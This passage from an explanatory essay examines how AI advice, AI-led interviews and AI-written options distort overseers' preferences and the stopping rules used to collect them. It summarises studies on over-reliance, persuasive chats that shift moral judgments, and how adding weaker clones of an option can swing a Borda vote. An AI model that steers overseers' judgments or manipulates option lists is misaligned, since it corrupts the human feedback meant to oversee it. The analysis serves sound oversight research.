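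These rates overstate the model's influence, because some people would have given the same answers without it. Comparing with the unaided group gives a better estimate. Suggestions raised accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9% on the 46 questions the model got right. On the 76 it got wrong, accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that chance could explain. Wrong suggestions therefore didn't make people less accurate on average, though their unaided accuracy was already too low to fall much. Xu and colleagues still see over-reliance, because the suggestions brought no clear benefit on the questions where people most needed to correct the model.

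Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared different kinds of help. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a judgment. The researchers divided participants into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked alone, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. They counted it as over-reliance if people did worse with help than without it on sentences the AI had judged wrongly. The table covers some of the groups' results on 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was low:

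| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Arguments for both answers | No clear change | No clear change |
| Overall judgment only | Higher | No clear change |
| Overall judgment and confidence | Higher | Lower |
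| Quotations, reasoning and judgments | 86% | Lower |
| All of these and confidence | 84% | Lower |

The quotations were the only form of help that benefited people when the AI was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. People who saw the AI's reasoning and judgments gained the most when it was right, but were misled when it was wrong. The groups were small, so finding no clear change doesn't prove that a form of help is harmless.

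The effects also changed over time. In a later round, participants from the same pool had more practice, and unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped, and the full output with judgments and confidence now made people less accurate overall. So a collector who tests an assistant at the start can't assume its effect will be the same at the end.

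AI advice also influences some people more than others. In an objective annotation task in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people with a more favourable view of AI corrected fewer of its errors, and performance bonuses made no meaningful difference. If people who like AI also tend to prefer certain options, the same advice will shift the answers of some parts of a population more than others.

### What changes when there is no correct answer

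Because these tasks have correct answers, the researchers could tell whether help improved people's judgments. If 45% of people prefer A before advice and 56% prefer it afterwards, there is no answer key for checking which figure is right. Jain and colleagues point out that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. Their experiment can't show how often advice makes a preference wrong, but it shows that people can move towards a displayed judgment even when it is mistaken. The effect might be weaker for preferences, since people may know what they like better than they know obscure facts, or stronger, because nobody can look up a preference to check it.

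*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) provides the closest evidence, from a preregistered experiment with 410 people on a task with several plausible answers. In the main part, participants chose which themes applied to 200 excerpts from conversations about vaccination and COVID-19 in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt, either alone or with suggestions from GPT-4.

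Without suggestions, a majority of the five applied 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. With suggestions, this rose to 81–87%, depending on how the screen displayed them. The theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 excerpts to 19, so the results would have given readers a different view of why people got vaccinated. The suggestions didn't save time, but people who saw them felt more confident. This isn't a direct test of preferences, but it is closer to one than fact-checking is, because choosing a theme is a matter of interpretation.

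Even unaided answers are an imperfect record of people's judgment. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected. They failed to notice 91% of the time, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. They could see only one response while explaining, so some may have forgotten their choice rather than lacked a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that for 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's view of whether the content was harmful. Weakly held preferences are presumably the easiest for advice to change. If they are also common on questions where the vote is close, advice will have the most influence on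 the questions that need the most answers.

### When a hundred answers are worth seventeen

Advice from a single AI system can also lead many people to make the same mistake. By Lee's formula for correlated votes, if every pair of answers has correlation ρ, n answers are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.05, 100 answers are worth about 17.

Advice can easily produce a correlation of this size. Suppose overseers are evenly split and an AI system is equally likely to recommend either option. Each person follows the recommendation with probability a and otherwise answers for herself. The correlation between two people's answers is then a², so it reaches 0.05 when people follow the advice only 22% of the time.

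On any one question, this raises the recommended option's share to about 61%. A collector who stops at an 8-vote lead will pick that option 97% of the time. She will also stop after 34 answers on average, compared with 64 without advice, because the shared error makes people agree more and the result look clearer. She can't estimate the correlation from one question, because everyone got the same recommendation on it. She would need answers to many questions, or a group that received different advice.

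In a study by Schroeder and colleagues, the share of GPT-4's labels that all five people applied rose from 8% when they worked alone to between 28% and 38% when they saw its suggestions. Researchers often treat agreement between annotators as a sign of reliability, but at least part of the agreement here came from the shared suggestions.

Using several AI advisers would help only if they made different errors. Schroeder and colleagues measured agreement between labels with a score that equals 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4 and Llama scored 0.62 against each other, but only 0.47 and 0.44, respectively, against unaided people. Giving half the overseers advice from GPT-4 and the other half advice from Llama would therefore leave much of the shared influence on their answers.

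### When the aided answer is the better one

An overseer may be unable to see an important difference between two options without help. Suppose overseers compare two programs, and the tidier one has a security flaw that few people would notice. Unaided, 60% of them prefer the tidier program. After an assistant points out the flaw and they confirm it, 90% prefer the other one. With enough unaided answers, a collector would confidently choose the tidier program, even though few overseers would prefer it if they knew about the flaw.

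This problem gets worse as AI systems improve. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) argue that supervising a system becomes harder the further its abilities exceed the overseer's. Their approach at Google DeepMind therefore uses AI to help people oversee sufficiently powerful systems. Jain and colleagues provide some support for this approach. They accepted the AI's judgment where it was confident and had people judge the other sentences with the help of quotations. Accuracy on the full set was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people worked without the quotations and 87.7% for the AI alone.

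If the collector wants to know what people choose after receiving a particular kind of help, the 56% in the first example is the right figure, and her sequential test is valid for it. In that case, she must specify the assistant and what it shows people before she begins, and keep both unchanged. If the developer updates the assistant halfway through, the early and late answers will measure different things.

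She also needs to know whether people are responding to the information or following the recommendation. If the security flaw is real, people should reach the same conclusion whichever competent assistant points it out. If the majority choice depends on which assistant people used, she can't describe the result simply as their informed preference.

### Does AI-led questioning change preferences?

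An AI interviewer may influence people without recommending anything, because it chooses which considerations to raise. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 200 American adults. In each of three rounds, participants read about a new dilemma facing another person, wrote advice and completed a questionnaire about their own values.

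For the second dilemma, some participants talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed the models to help people think without recommending an action or promoting any value. The control group read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. People who talked with a model gave more priority to personal goals, such as achievement, relative to social ones than the control group did. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model, and had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which everyone considered without AI.

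As a rough illustration, suppose people choose A whenever their personal focus is above a certain level, and half do so without AI. A shift of 0.4 standard deviations would raise that share to about 66%. The effect on actual choices is probably smaller, because real choices depend on much more than one value, and Rahman and colleagues found no detectable convergence in the advice people wrote. Still, someone who records preferences right after an AI-led conversation may capture priorities that fade by the next task.

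An AI system can cause longer-lasting changes when it tries to persuade. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats designed to change moral judgments had effects that lasted two weeks, while neutral chats had none.

Even one changed preference can undo a certain result. In the example of nine overseers, five people's answers made A the certain Condorcet winner. If one of those five later puts B above A, only four of them still prefer A to B. A collector who has already stopped asking questions won't find out. If the change happens before she stops, her records may contain answers that the same person would no longer give together.

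Studies of AI-led interviews rarely address this question. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) lists the designs of earlier studies, only a few of which compared an AI interviewer with fixed questions. The outcomes listed for those few were marketing ratings or data quality, which don't show whether the interview changed people's preferences.

AI-written questions can also measure something different from pairwise queries. In generative task elicitation, a language model writes the questions and may ask people to describe their priorities in words. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared such statements with the ratings that 1,396 people in the PRISM dataset gave to AI responses. People who said an attribute mattered to them gave higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it, but they didn't favour responses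 that scored higher on text-based measures of it. Those measures may have been poor, but the result is a reason not to treat stated priorities and choices between responses as interchangeable evidence in a stopping rule.

### When AI writes the options

Some AI systems write new options during elicitation. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), 100 participants gave their opinions in their own words, and a language model helped turn these into five representative statements. The model predicted how much each person would like a new statement and wrote statements intended to appeal to particular groups. This can uncover common ground that no participant put into words. A follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), used GPT-4o for both tasks. It found that writing statements was harder than predicting people's responses, and tried to compensate for the model's limitations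 by considering many candidates.

The Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind, also uses people's reactions to write better options. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the procedure:

1. People write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model writes a set of candidate group statements, for example 32.
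3. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule selects the winner of this simulated election.
4. People rank a few of the best candidates and write critiques of the winner.
5. The system writes and selects revised statements in the same way, and people vote again.

In the original experiment, the researchers decided beforehand to stop after one round of critiques. Participants endorsed the system's statements more than those of human mediators, and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that over 56% preferred the AI's statements. Groups were also less divided afterwards, which suggests that some people changed their minds. It is less clear that they became better informed, because the system is not designed to provide information (*Democratic AI is Possible*, 2024). Participants may still have learned something from reading statements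 that reflected other people's views.

Any certainty about a winner applies only to the options people could compare. In the nine-overseer example, A's maximum regret under Borda was 3 points after the first ten answers. Suppose an AI system then adds a fourth option, D. Each of A's five supporters could rank D one place above A, and each of the other four could rank D first and A last. D could lead A by 5 + 12 = 17 points, so a collector who would have stopped at 3 points would have to ask more questions. A is also no longer certain to be the Condorcet winner, because nobody has compared it with D.

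A new option can even change the result without winning. In the earlier case where B won under Borda by 13 points to A's 10, suppose the AI system adds D, which resembles A but is slightly worse:

| People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A, B, C | A, D, B, C |
| 4 | B, C, A | B, C, A, D |

A now wins with 19 points to B's 17, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Under Borda, whoever writes the options can therefore help A by adding weaker versions of it. A is the Condorcet winner with or without D, because everyone prefers A to D.

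The collector can avoid these problems by closing the list before she asks the questions that decide when to stop. If she must allow new options later, she can test each one against the current winner with fresh answers and reserve part of the permitted error rate for these tests. For example, she could allow 2.5% for the original list, 1.25% for the first addition, and half the previous amount for each later one, so the total never exceeds 5%.

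She can also estimate whether more options are worth writing. If a fixed AI system writes candidates independently and a single fixed score ranks them, the best of 32 has about a 1 in 33 chance of losing to the next candidate. For a stronger check, she can choose the winner and then compare it with 59 new candidates. If it beats them all, she can be 95% confident that it would lose to fewer than 5% of the candidates this system writes. This assumes that each comparison gives the right result, and the check can't detect good options that the system would almost never write.

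### Checking the effect of help

The most direct check is to assign some overseers at random to answer without help. In the first example, a test at the 5% level would need about 430 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the change from 45% to 56%. That is far more than the 118 aided answers that led the collector to the wrong conclusion. If she wants the unaided majority, she would do better to run the stopping rule on unaided answers alone, which would take about 136 answers. An unaided control group makes more sense when she can combine many questions to estimate how much people follow the advice on average.

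Randomising the direction of the advice requires fewer overseers if people are equally willing to follow it either way. Suppose 45% of overseers would choose A without advice, and the assistant recommends A to half of them and B to the other half. If a fifth of the people who disagree with the advice switch, A gets 56% in the first group and 36% in the second. The 20-point gap measures how strongly people follow the advice, and about 125 people in each group would be enough to detect it. The average is 46%, so B correctly keeps its majority. But half the overseers receive a recommendation that the assistant would not otherwise have made, which could be unacceptable if a wrong choice would harm someone.

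The experiments have tried only some of the possible checks:

| Check | What it can show | Where researchers tried it |
|---|---|---|
| A separate unaided group | The average effect of help | Jain and colleagues; Xu and colleagues; Schroeder and colleagues |
| Fixed text in place of a conversation | The effect of the conversation itself | Rahman and colleagues |
| A later measurement without AI | Whether the change lasts | Rahman and colleagues |
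| Advice in a random direction | How strongly people follow advice | None of these four studies |
| The same stopping rule with and without help | Whether help changes the decision or the stopping time | None of these four studies |

The collector could also ask for an answer before showing any advice and then let the overseer revise it. Recording both answers would show who switched. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which making people commit to an initial decision reduced over-reliance. However, an overseer may stick to her first answer to appear consistent, even after learning something that should change her mind. The collector would still need to decide beforehand which answer counts towards the stopping rule.
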